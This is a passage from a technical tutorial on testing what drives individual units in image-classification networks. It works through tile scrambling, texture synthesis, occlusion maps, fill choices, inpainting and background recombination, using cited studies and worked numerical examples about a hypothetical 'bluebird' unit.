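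Small tiles can also break up long contours, such as the curve of a wing. *Express detection of visual objects by primate superior colliculus neurons* acknowledges that its grid-scrambled images may have disrupted long contours as well as the overall arrangement of the objects.

Random shuffling often moves pieces of the bird to the corners and fills the centre with sky. If the unit gives more weight to the centre, its response will fall for that reason alone. *Evidencing a place for the hippocampus within the core scene processing network* describes images whose squares were rearranged concentrically, from the middle outward, to preserve the spread of visual information across the picture. The same method would keep most of the bluebird near the centre.

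### Moving whole parts

Tile borders cut through heads and wings, so a fall in the unit's response might come from broken parts or from their new positions. To separate these two causes, we can outline the head, wings, tail and legs, cut them out, fill the gaps with matching background and paste the parts elsewhere. As a control, we cut the parts out and paste them back where they were.

Suppose the unit's response, as a fraction of its response to the original image, is 0.90 for the sham version, 0.80 for the version with moved parts, and 0.40 for the four-by-four tile shuffle. Moving the intact parts reduces the response by only about a ninth relative to the sham, so most of the loss under tile shuffling must come from something else, such as cut parts or tile borders.

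If moving the parts lowers the response, we can look for the spatial relation that matters by testing one rearrangement at a time. Swapping the head and tail changes the bird's overall layout, while moving the eye to the other end of the head changes only the layout of the face. Swapping the head and tail also changes the silhouette, so we should compare it with an edit that changes the silhouette by a similar amount without moving any part to the wrong place, such as raising a wing.

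### Synthesising an image without the layout

Cutting out parts by hand requires deciding what counts as a part. Texture synthesis avoids this by copying local patterns. It works like style transfer without the content loss: the new image only has to match the Gram matrices of the bluebird photograph, so nothing keeps the beak near the eye unless both fit within one of the copied patterns. We can restore some of the layout by matching the Gram matrices separately in each quarter of the image, or in each sixteenth. Plotting the unit's response at each setting gives a curve much like the one for tile size, but these images have no tile borders.

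The Gram matrices should come from a different network than the one we are testing, for the same reason as with style transfer. The choice of layers also matters, because matching early layers preserves little more than edges and colours, while matching a deep filter that responds to a whole head may cause the synthesis to reproduce whole heads. An image can therefore lack the bird's overall layout but still contain the layout of its face.

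Echavarria and colleagues used a different set of measurements and also controlled the outline. They measured the distance from the centre of each object to its edge in 360 directions and scrambled this profile to produce a new outline. They filled the new outline with noise, which they adjusted to match the object's local measurements. The result has an irregular outline and the object's surface structure, but isn't a picture of the object.

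*Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* reports that, for some categories, people could name the category of even the simplest synthesised images better than chance. They were more accurate with natural objects than with artificial ones, and with colour images than with greyscale ones. A synthesised colour photograph of a bluebird may therefore still be recognisable as a bird from its blue feathers alone, even if the layout has not survived. Asking people to point to the bird's head and seeing whether they agree is a better manipulation check than asking them to name the category.

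### Can a convolutional network learn spatial relations?

A unit can depend on the arrangement of parts only if the network can combine information about where they are. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) tested whether networks can do this in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*. They scrambled features inside the network instead of pixels, which leaves each local feature intact and adds no borders to the image.

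They used three sets of images: 75,471 line drawings in 125 categories, 37,322 colour photographs of animals in 50 categories, and the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained a base network to classify the images. Its receptive fields were 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels wide, on images 224 pixels wide. Training lasted 50 passes through ImageNet or 75 passes through either of the smaller sets.
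2. They froze this network and removed its final classification stage, which left a grid of features.
3. They trained a second network to classify the images from this grid. It could combine features from across the whole image.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the second network after rearranging the positions in the grid. The rearrangement was random but stayed the same throughout training.

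With the grid in its normal order, the second network greatly improved accuracy on drawings when the base network had small receptive fields. The improvement on photographs was small. With the rearranged grid, the improvement on drawings was smaller for receptive fields of 11 and 23 pixels, and the improvement on photographs disappeared. A fixed rearrangement removes no information, but it separates neighbouring features, which makes them harder for small filters to combine. A version of the second network that could not combine features from different positions barely improved accuracy, so the added depth does not explain the result.

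Farahat and colleagues also trained with the grid in its normal order and then rearranged it during testing. Accuracy fell sharply for drawings, less for ImageNet, and only slightly for the animal photographs. Swapping only neighbouring features had a much smaller effect. Convolutional networks can therefore learn spatial relations, but how much they use them depends on the images.

The effect of scrambling also depends on the category. For each ImageNet class, Farahat and colleagues divided the F1 score after scrambling by the score before it. F1 combines precision and hit rate. With 11-pixel receptive fields, this ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across classes that the network had recognised reliably. Rapeseed, brain coral and zebra were among the least affected, and water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart among the most affected. The range for the animal photographs was narrower,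 from 0.61 to 0.96.

These ratios describe classification, so a ratio of 0.05 does not mean that the class output kept 5 percent of its activation. To test a unit, we would rearrange the features in an earlier layer and record the unit's activation. That layer's receptive fields should be about the size of a part. If they cover the whole bird, each position may already encode how the parts are arranged, and rearranging the positions would not remove that information.

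Even for drawings, widening the base network's receptive fields beyond 47 pixels had little effect on accuracy. A square of that width covers about 4 percent of the image. Farahat and colleagues concluded that their networks used arrangements of intermediate size and found no evidence that the networks captured the global shape of objects. In a picture filled by a bluebird, such an arrangement would be closer to a beak and an eye than to a head and a tail.

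### When people see the difference and a layer does not

In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) compared photographs of objects with synthesised images that had similar features in scrambled arrangements. People could pick out the real object. They also built observer models, which make the same choice using only brain responses or network activations. Models based on either category-selective regions of the visual cortex or ImageNet-trained networks failed at the task.

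This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Farahat and colleagues. A network may use the arrangement of parts within a region the size of a face or a wheel, which a synthesised image can preserve while scrambling the object as a whole. A network that can learn spatial relations also need not use them for photographs it can classify without them.

A unit labelled "bluebird" may respond just as strongly to a jumble of bluebird features as to an intact bluebird. If it does, "bluebird features in any arrangement" would describe it better.

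An observer model that uses a whole layer cannot show whether a particular unit is sensitive to the arrangement of parts. Suppose a layer has 2,048 units, and the responses of 2,047 of them differ by 0.1 between any two test images. The remaining unit responds at 1 to the real object and at 0 to every scramble. The distance between the real object and a scramble is only about 2 percent larger than the distance between two scrambles, and ordinary variation between images could easily hide that difference. The layer would appear insensitive to arrangement even though the response of one unit depends on it completely.

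*Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* reports recordings from 258 sites on five electrode arrays in a region of the human brain that responds to objects. All five arrays responded more to intact than to scrambled pictures of people and animals, but the size of the difference varied within the region. Its d′ (the difference between the two average responses in standard deviations) ranged from 0.26 on one array to 2.70 on another. We can calculate d′ for a network unit in the same way, from its responses to intact and synthesised bluebirds.

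Other studies differ on how much category-selective cortex depends on texture. In *The representation of shape and texture in category‐selective regions of ventral‐temporal cortex*, Coggan, Watson and colleagues (2022) changed the texture of faces and houses while preserving their overall shape. Shape, but not texture, predicted the response patterns in face and place regions. Both cues mattered in a second experiment, which measured how responses adapted to repeated images. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports that neurons in macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, were reliably tuned to both shape and texture, but that their responses grouped images more by texture. A group of neurons can thus contain shape information that a simple comparison of its responses misses. According to Jagadeesh's dissertation, *Texture and object representation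 for human visual perception (2022)*, attention is needed to turn these texture-like responses into a form that better supports object perception.

Training also affects the result. In the shuffling test by Burgert and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with modern training kept much more of its accuracy than one with basic training. A result from an older ImageNet network may therefore not hold for units in a newer one, even if the architecture is the same.

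### Face neurons that respond to images without a face

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with "face neurons", which respond more to faces than to other objects. The parallel is useful, though Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) caution in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses* that artificial networks do not reproduce the brain's category selectivity exactly.

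Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, looked for images that would excite face neurons in macaques without looking like faces. They counted a neuron as a face neuron if it scored above 0.5 on the CCMAS formula, applied to its average responses to faces and to other objects. When both averages are positive, this means the neuron responds more than three times as strongly to faces. An algorithm then generated images and used the neuron's responses to produce new ones that excited it more. The final images drove face neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired 64 spikes per second above its background rate for these images, compared with 26 for human faces.

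People then rated how face-like each image was from 1 to 5, said whether it contained a face, and clicked where they thought the mouth was. The last column of this table shows the entropy of the clicks, which is zero if everyone clicks in the same place.

| Images | Rating | Said it contained a face | Spread of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 4.9 | 94% | 0.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the image generator | 3.1 | 84% | 1.4 |
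| Images evolved for face neurons | 1.6 | 19% | 2.2 |
| Images evolved for non-face neurons | 1.4 | 11% | 2.5 |
| Photographs of other objects | 1.2 | 5% | 2.6 |

The redrawn faces control for the generator's inability to produce realistic photographs. People recognised most of them as faces, so the generator's style does not explain the low ratings of the evolved images. The mouth test would also work as a manipulation check for scrambled bluebirds, with people clicking on the head instead of the mouth.

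The "face" label was still informative for ordinary images, since face neurons tended to respond more to those that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. But the evolved images produced strong responses despite low ratings. Bardon and colleagues concluded that the neurons respond to visual features common in faces and not to the concept of a face. They could not rule out that monkeys see the evolved images as more face-like than people do.

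The experiment shows that a recognisable face is not necessary for a strong response, but it does not isolate the effect of arrangement. An evolved image might preserve a small arrangement that the neuron responds to, such as a dark spot above a curved edge. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (Lappe, Bognár and colleagues, 2024) cites a more direct test using objects that happen to look like faces. Face neurons responded to these objects even after scrambling had destroyed the resemblance.

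### Finding what an object shares with a body

Lappe and colleagues studied neurons in macaques that respond more to bodies than to objects, and asked why some objects excite them anyway. They recorded responses to 475 pictures of a computer-generated monkey in different poses. For each recording site, they used only these pictures to fit a model that predicts the response as a weighted sum of ResNet-50 features. They then tested whether the model could predict responses to objects.

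Predicted and recorded responses to objects were significantly and positively correlated at 93.7 percent of sites in one region and 95.3 percent in another. Features that explain the response to bodies therefore also help explain the response to objects. A significant correlation can still be weak. The researchers also chose objects with very high and very low predicted responses, which probably made the correlations stronger than they would be for random objects.

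To see which features were involved, they looked for the body picture most similar to each object, counting only features that matter to the site. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the feature activations for two images and $w$ contains the model's weights, the similarity is

$$s = \frac{\langle a_1 \odot w,\; a_2 \odot w \rangle}{\lVert a_1 \odot w \rVert \, \lVert a_2 \odot w \rVert}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each activation by its own weight. Suppose the activations are (3, 0, 2) for an object and (3, 4, 0) for a body. Without weights, their similarity is 0.50. If the weights are (1, 0, 1), the second feature no longer counts and the similarity rises to 0.83.

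The method then highlights the pixels in both pictures that most affect the shared features. In many pairs, the highlighted part of the object resembled a limb, tail, head or torso. For example, long, thin structures activated the same features as arms and shoulders. For some objects that produced a strong response, the method found no shared feature, so either the body pictures lacked the relevant feature or the model missed it.

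The same comparison works for a class output in a network such as ResNet-50, and the weights don't have to be estimated because the output is already a weighted sum of the previous layer's pooled activations. If a blue jacket activates the bluebird output, we can find the bluebird photograph most similar to it by this measure and highlight what the two share. The highlighted region is only a candidate cue until we test it. Lappe and colleagues suggest showing the animals only the highlighted fragments and recording whether the neurons still respond.

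## Covering and deleting parts of the image

Lappe and colleagues' method highlights the region of a picture that may drive a unit. We can test this by covering the region and recording how far the activation falls, or by covering everything else and recording how much activation remains.

### Sliding a square across the image

To search a whole photograph, we slide a cover across it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with a grey square and recorded the total activation of one channel for each position of the square. The procedure has four steps:

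1. Record the unit's activation $a(x)$ on the intact photograph $x$.
2. Choose the width of the square, its fill $v$, and the stride, which is the number of pixels the square moves each time.
3. Place the square in one corner, record the activation, move the square by one stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.
4. Plot the drop in activation at each position as a map.

If $M_p$ is 1 inside the square at position $p$ and 0 elsewhere, the drop is

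$$D(p) = a(x) - a\big((1 - M_p)\odot x + M_p \odot v\big)$$

A positive $D(p)$ means that covering that place lowers the activation, and a negative one means that covering it raises the activation.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face with the square lowered both the channel's activation and the probability of the class "Pomeranian". In a photograph of a car, the channel responded most to some text on the car, but the class output was most sensitive to the wheel. So an occlusion map of a class output cannot replace a map of the hidden unit. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) contains similar maps for single channels of GoogLeNet. One depended mostly on the eyes of animals and another mostly on the background.

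The width of the square determines which cues the map can show. Suppose a unit responds to blue feathers wherever they appear, and its activation is an average over positions. If the bird covers 10,000 pixels, a square 11 pixels wide hides 121 of them, so the activation falls by roughly 1 percent wherever on the bird we put the square. The map looks almost empty, even though feathers produce the whole response. A square 100 pixels wide would reveal the effect but could not show whether the head or the wing mattered more, so making the map at several widths is worthwhile.

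A small stride gives a detailed map but requires many images. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used 11-pixel squares of random content and a stride of 3, which took about 5,000 altered copies of each photograph. They centred each map on the place where the unit responded most, then averaged the maps over the unit's top photographs to measure the region that actually affects the unit. In the last convolutional stage, the network's architecture implies a receptive field 195 pixels wide, but the measured region was only about 72 pixels wide in a network trained on scenes and 70 in one trained on ImageNet, or about a seventh of the receptive field's area.

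Covering a part may lower the unit's activation in only one photograph, so we should check whether it has the same effect in others. Zeiler and Fergus covered the left eye, the right eye or the nose in five photographs of dogs and compared whether each feature in a layer rose or fell. In the fifth layer, the disagreement between dogs was lower when they covered one of these parts (0.067 to 0.079) than when they covered randomly chosen places (0.107).

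### Revealing one part alone

The complementary test keeps one region and fills the rest of the image with a neutral colour:

$$R(p) = a\big(M_p \odot x + (1 - M_p)\odot v\big) - a(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the activation on an image that contains only the fill. We subtract it because some units respond to a plain grey image.

Covering tests whether a part is necessary, and revealing tests whether it is sufficient. The results can be very different, as in these invented responses of two units to a bluebird's head:

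| Image | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bird | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Head covered | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Only the head revealed | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Plain grey | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Covering the head lowers unit A's activation by only 0.05, so an occlusion map would show almost nothing there, yet the head alone produces 80 percent of the full response. Unit B's map would mark the head as very important, but the head alone produces little activation. In the terms of the factorial design, the head and body are redundant cues for unit A, because either one is enough to activate it, and jointly required cues for unit B.

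Revealing only one part of the image also removes its surroundings. If a bird's head on plain grey produces a response of only 0.15, we can reveal the whole bird on plain grey before concluding that the response is low because the body is missing. If the whole bird produces only 0.20, most of the response to the original image depends on the background or on the image looking like a photograph.

Zhou and colleagues searched for the smallest part of a photograph that a network could still classify correctly. They divided the image into segments, removed the one whose loss lowered the correct class's score least, and repeated this until the network got the answer wrong. When they used segments that people had outlined by hand, 87 percent of the reduced bedroom images still contained the bed, but only 28 percent contained a wall and 21 percent a window. Of the reduced bookstore images, 96 percent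 still contained a bookcase.

For a hidden unit, we could stop removing parts when the activation falls below half of its original value. The parts left in the final image are sufficient to produce that much activation, but other parts may be sufficient too. For unit A, the search would remove the head first, because that lowers the activation by only 0.05, and might end with an image of the body. It would never show that the head alone can drive the unit.

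### What the cover adds to the image

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so we have to fill any region we delete, and the unit may respond to the fill. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this problem for the predictions of whole networks. When they blacked out 16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Many predictions changed even when the researchers covered the least relevant squares first. By the time they had covered a quarter of the image, the new predictions had little to do with what it showed.

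An occlusion test of the "crossword puzzle" output unit could easily suggest that it responds to flatworms or dogs when it is responding to a pattern of black squares. A bluebird unit is more likely to show a drop in activation that has nothing to do with the covered part. To measure this effect, we put an identical square on a part of the photograph that contains no candidate cue. If a square over the head lowers the activation by 0.30 and a square over empty sky lowers it by 0.20, only about 0.10 is specific to the head.

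The colour of the fill also matters. Jain and colleagues tried eight fill colours with LIME, a method that switches regions of an image on and off to estimate how much each contributes to a decision. For the ResNet-50, the most important regions under different colours agreed barely more than randomly chosen regions would. Grey is no more neutral than other colours for a unit that might respond to colour, so we should repeat the test with several fills.

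Covering an object can also leave one of its cues visible. If we trace a bluebird exactly and fill the outline with grey, we leave a grey silhouette of a bird. A unit driven by the outline would keep responding, and we might wrongly conclude that its response doesn't depend on the bird. Covering a larger region with a different shape removes the outline, but it also hides some of the background.

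With a vision transformer, we can delete part of an image without filling the gap. The transformer divides the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position, so we can remove a region by leaving out its tokens. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer tested this way kept its original answers even when they removed large parts of the image, and that when an answer did change, the new one was usually still related to the picture.

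Dropping patch tokens complicates averaging a unit's response over the image. Suppose an image has 196 patches and a unit returns 4 on the 49 that show the bird and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 1. If we drop 98 background patches and average over the rest, the result is 2, although the response to the bird has not changed. Dividing the sum by the original 196 keeps the average at 1.

Jain and colleagues also reduced the problem in the ResNet by retraining it on images with half of the patches blacked out. This doesn't help us study an existing unit, because the retrained network has different units.

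### Choosing a fill

*IBO* (2024), a study of microscope images of tissue, describes common ways to fill a covered region and their weaknesses. Black pixels produce unrealistic images. Blurring removes fine detail but preserves the overall structure. Drawing pixel values at random from the image's own range of colours looks more realistic but can still leave artefacts. *IBO* proposes inpainting, in which a generative model fills the region with plausible content.

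For a bluebird unit, the fills differ in which cues they leave behind:

| Fill | Blue remains | Feather texture remains | Outline remains | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, cut to the bird's outline | no | no | yes | a grey bird shape |
| Grey square larger than the bird | no | no | no | straight edges and a grey block |
| Strong blur over the bird | mostly | no | partly | an unnaturally smooth area |
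| Inpainted background | no, if it works | no, if it works | no, if it works | new objects |

A unit driven by blue would lose its response if we covered the blue part of the image with a grey square, but keep most of it if we blurred that part instead. This difference is evidence that colour matters more than fine texture, so we should not treat the blurred image as a failed deletion.

Inpainting leaves the most natural image but gives us less control over its content. In one test in *Object-level Scene Deocclusion* (2024), a teddy bear partly hid an album, and an inpainting model could complete the bear instead of the album. Enlarging the region to be filled so that it covered the whole bear could make the model produce new and unexpected objects. A model that fills the gap left by a bluebird's head might likewise paint another head. Inpainted images therefore need a manipulation check,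 such as asking people whether they can see a head.

### Partial covering in network units and monkey neurons

Neuroscientists have covered parts of objects to test whether a neuron keeps its preferences. In a 1995 experiment, researchers recorded neurons in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of monkeys while covering parts of simple shapes. The neurons responded less as more of a shape was covered, but they continued to prefer the same shapes.

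Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex and convolutional networks*, tried a similar experiment on AlexNet and VGG-16. The images contained black outlines on a noisy background, with black blocks covering 20, 50 or 90 percent of the image. Tripp took the 500 units with the strongest responses in the second-to-last layer of each network and averaged their responses over ten random arrangements of the blocks. Each unit's ranking of the shapes by response strength tended to stay the same, but covering reduced the units' responses much more than it had reduced the neurons'. With half the image covered, the VGG-16 units responded very little, and about equally, to every shape.

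Some of this loss came from how the cover looked. A black block over a black outline makes it hard to tell where the shape ends and the block begins. When Tripp drew the shapes in red, the units lost less of their response. Blurring the blocks to imitate the moving covers in some of the monkey experiments also reduced the loss, and AlexNet's responses then resembled those of the neurons. The monkeys also had the advantage of seeing each shape appear after its cover, whereas a network receives a single still image.

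The VGG-16 result therefore shows how badly one early network handled black outlines behind black blocks, but it is weak evidence about photographs of birds or newer networks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, made a loosely comparable measurement on photographs. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier of VGG19 and ResNet-50, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a random patch, 48 pixels wide, into a corner. The average activation fell by about a tenth in both networks, and by about a fifth when the patch was 64 pixels wide. But these patches covered less than a tenth of the image, mostly away from the main object, and both architectures are about a decade old, so the experiment does not show whether units in current networks would still respond to a half-covered object.

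### Deleting the labelled object with an image editor

An image editor can remove an object and fill in the scene behind it, leaving no visible cover. *LINE* used Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a generative editing model, with a one-line instruction to remove whatever the unit's label named. The photographs came from Places365, a collection of scenes, and the units from the final pooled layer of a ResNet50. The activations of the units labelled "volcano" and "steam train" fell almost to zero after the edits. Removing or altering the barometer lowered the activation of a third unit, labelled "barometer".

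*LINE* also lists several failures:

- The editor left the named object in some photographs.
- It changed parts of other photographs that had nothing to do with the label.
- For one unit, the activation rose in one of the six edited photographs.
- The edited image sometimes had a different resolution from the original, which could lower the activation by itself.

The change of resolution is the most serious of these problems, because it lowers the unit's activation just as a successful deletion would. Resizing the original and edited images to the same resolution would help, but might not remove every trace of the change. A sham edit, such as removing a cloud behind the steam train, would show how much of the drop comes from the editing itself.

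The volcano and the steam train are good examples of what a deletion can show, but they do not establish how often it works. *LINE* tested a random subset of units, but only among those strongly associated with their labels, and illustrated the outcome with photographs. Even if the volcano and steam-train units had been a random sample of all labelled units, two successes would be compatible with a success rate as low as 22 percent, which would produce two successes in a row about 5 percent of the time ($0.22^2 \approx 0.05$). Estimating the rate would require choosing the units and photographs in advance, discarding failed edits without looking at the activations, and reporting all the remaining results.

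### Units that respond because something is absent

Covering a part shows only the effect of something that is in the photograph. Hesse and colleagues studied units whose activation depends partly on something that is missing. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation:

$$a([x, C = 1]) < a([x, C = 0])$$

$C$ is 1 when the concept is present in image $x$ and 0 otherwise. A network can produce this effect by giving the unit a negative weight from a detector for the concept and a source of positive activation, such as another feature or a constant.

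For example, a bluebird unit might add 1 for a small blue bird and subtract 0.7 for a crest, which blue jays have and bluebirds don't. Its activation would be 1 for a bluebird and 0.3 for a blue jay. An occlusion map of a bluebird can't show the crest's effect, because the bird has no crest to cover. On a photograph of a blue jay, covering the crest would raise the activation from 0.3 to 1, so $D(p)$ would be −0.7. *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) describes occlusion maps that add up the absolute changes in each channel. These maps would lose the sign and mark the crest as strongly as a part that excites the unit.

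A rise in activation is not conclusive either, because the fill may have added something that excites the unit. Hesse and colleagues therefore worked in the other direction. They searched ImageNet for the patches that produced the lowest activation in each channel, before the step that sets negative values to zero. They then pasted these patches into the corners of the photographs that activated the channel most. Random patches served as a control for the borders and the unusual appearance. These are the average activations with 48-pixel patches:

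| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The values for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, are not comparable with the others because they are based on the lowest activation over all tokens instead of the average.

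The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random patches for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 units in the transformer. The least activating patches often came from categories similar to the one that excited the channel. For example, a channel important for recognising border collies responded least to features of other dogs, such as Leonbergers.

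These counts are less surprising than they may seem, because almost any unit with negative weights will respond weakly to some patch in a large dataset, and the researchers chose patches that produced weak responses. The averages in the two convolutional networks also include negative values, so a patch in the corner can lower a channel's average without changing its response to the main object.

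Hesse and colleagues also tested whether the suppression affects decisions. For each photograph that the ResNet-50 had classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted in the eight patches that activated it least. This changed the network's answer for 84 percent of the photographs, compared with 8 percent for random patches. But a patch showing another animal can also provide evidence for that animal. When they prevented any unit's activation from rising, the answer changed for 8.2 percent of the photographs with the least activating patches and 3.5 percent with random ones. Suppression alone therefore had a measurable effect, but a much smaller one than in the first comparison, where activations could also rise.

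Hesse and colleagues also adapted attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image raises or lowers an activation. Researchers usually apply these methods to images of the unit's own category, where a concept that suppresses the unit rarely appears. Hesse and colleagues instead applied them to images of other categories and looked for negative contributions. They tested this on a small network trained to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. For the "no green pixel" output, the usual method highlighted only the other coloured pixels, while the adapted one highlighted the green pixel. Adding a green pixel lowered that output from 0.22 to −0.11 on average, which confirmed the adapted method's attribution.

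### When the active patch is not the cause

In a vision transformer, the patch where a feature is most active can be far from the part of the image that activates it. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found such SAE features in CLIP's image encoder. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background. Spilled pills elsewhere in the picture activated it, but only when a frowning face was also present.

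The activation map highlights the floor and not the pills, so anyone who used it to choose what to cover would miss the pills. Blacking out the inactive parts, as Ferrando and colleagues did in one version of their labelling test, would hide the pills and leave the floor visible. Covering each part of the picture in turn with a sliding square should still find both the pills and the face, since the feature needs both. Revealing either one alone would produce little response, so a test that reveals parts of the image would have to show them together.

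Han and colleagues' method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), uses an attribution method to trace a feature's activation back through the SAE and the transformer and score each image patch's contribution. To check the scores, the researchers started with a blank image and added patches from the original photograph, highest scores first. They recorded how quickly the feature's activation returned and compared this with adding the most active patches first. Adding patches by attribution score restored the activation faster in the layers they tested. The advantage was smaller, but still present, for features whose active patches did show the cause. Of the four attribution methods they compared, Attention-LRP, which is designed for transformers, worked best.

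To see how common the problem is, they inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose active patches did not match the parts with high scores. Few of these mismatched features appeared before layer 9, and those few were active only at the class token, an extra token that does not correspond to any part of the image. The share of mismatched features peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22.

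That figure is a rough estimate. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements were subjective, and even if every judgement were correct, 14 out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 22 percent. The first 100 features may also be unrepresentative. The researchers used Matryoshka SAEs, which train the earliest features to reconstruct the network's activations without the later ones, so those features tend to be broader.

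## Changing the background and accompanying objects

Covering a bluebird shows how much the unit's response depends on the bird, but not what the branch and the sky contribute. To measure their contribution, we put the same bird in different surroundings and also present its usual surroundings without it.

### Recombining objects and scenes

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the bird out of a photograph and fill the gap, which leaves an empty version of its own scene.
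2. Paste the bird into other scenes of the usual kind, such as woods and gardens, into unusual scenes, such as kitchens, and onto plain grey. Keep its size and position the same.
3. Show each of these backgrounds without the bird.
4. Average the unit's responses over many birds and many scenes.

Suppose the bluebird unit gives these results, as fractions of its response to unedited bluebird photographs:

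| | Usual scene | Unusual scene | Plain grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebird | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| No bird | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first two columns form a factorial design, so we can calculate the effects of object and context as before:

$$\text{object} = \frac{(0.90 - 0.30) + (0.55 - 0.05)}{2} = 0.55 \qquad\qquad \text{context} = \frac{(0.90 - 0.55) + (0.30 - 0.05)}{2} = 0.30$$

The unit responds mainly to the bird, but the scene also matters. Its response to a bird is 0.35 higher in a usual scene than in an unusual one. Compared with a plain grey background, the usual scene raises the response by 0.25 and the unusual scene lowers it by 0.10. An unusual scene such as a kitchen may contain something that suppresses the unit.

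The same design works for an accompanying object, such as a bird feeder, but it needs one more kind of image, showing the bird and feeder apart. If the feeder raises the response only when the bird is sitting on it, the unit depends on how the two are arranged and not just on the feeder's presence.

### What pasting adds to the image

A pasted bird often has a hard edge or a thin rim of its old background. It may also be too large for the new scene, or lit from the wrong side. The sham edit here is to fill the gap and paste the bird back into its own scene. This control can miss the effect of the rim, because a rim of old sky is invisible against the same sky. Pasting the bird into a different scene of the usual kind makes the rim visible.

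Suppose the unit's response is 1.00 to the original photograph, 0.93 when the bird is pasted back into its own scene, 0.90 when it is pasted into another usual scene, and 0.55 when it is pasted into an unusual one. Pasting then lowers the response by 0.07, changing to another usual scene lowers it by a further 0.03, and making the scene unusual lowers it by a further 0.35.

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the same-class background control matters when testing a whole network's decisions. Xiao and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish, and cut out the objects. They pasted each object onto a background from another image of the same class (Mixed-Same) or from an image of a random class (Mixed-Rand). A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2 percent of the original images correctly, 82.3 percent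 of Mixed-Same and 76.3 percent of Mixed-Rand. Accuracy therefore fell by 19.9 points between the originals and Mixed-Rand, but only 6 of those points separate Mixed-Rand from Mixed-Same and can be attributed to the mismatched background. Some of the other 13.9 points were probably lost because the object was no longer in its own scene. Xiao and colleagues did not paste objects back into their own scenes, which would have separated this effect from the damage done by pasting.

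We can compare a unit's responses to the two kinds of image pair by pair. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images that contain the same object in the same place and at the same size. It also uses the object on a neutral background as a second reference, to check that a result doesn't depend on one particular replacement scene.

An image can still reveal information about an object after it has been removed. *OAMixer* (2022) calls it controversial whether a network should be able to classify images in which the object's silhouette remains. A black rectangle hides the outline but still shows the object's size. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black backgrounds and tested it on images with the object removed. It classified about 23 percent correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing, which they attribute to the visible size of the gap.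 They covered the gap with repeated strips of the remaining background rather than using generative inpainting, because an inpainting model might learn to fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

Each object should be shown in many scenes, not just one usual and one unusual one, because a few scenes can have very large effects. Xiao and colleagues pasted objects from other classes onto backgrounds taken from insect photographs. The most misleading of these backgrounds made a ResNet-50 classify up to 52 percent of the objects as insects, but most had much less effect. We should therefore plot the unit's response for each scene as well as the average.

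### Grading the mismatch

Instead of sorting scenes into usual and unusual, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, ranked them by how far they are from the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, supervising the inpainting by hand because automatic filling often left traces of the object. Each empty scene kept the class of the object that had been in it. The distance between that class $i$ and the class $j$ of a pasted object is

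$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert u_j \rVert}$$

where $u_i$ contains the weights that a classifier uses to score class $i$. Bersch and colleagues rescaled these distances and averaged them over ten classifiers.

In all 35 networks they tested, accuracy declined with distance, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest scenes to the most distant. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's position and size and, in a separate sample, for visible borders. They could not fully rule out that some objects look wrong in, or blend into, particular scenes. The trend also varied by scene type. Accuracy usually fell with distance in natural scenes but more often rose in places such as rooms and streets.

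We could show the labelled object in five or six scenes, each less like its usual setting than the last, and plot the unit's response. A steady decline would be better evidence that context affects the response than a single difference between a wood and a kitchen, which might be due to something odd about that kitchen.

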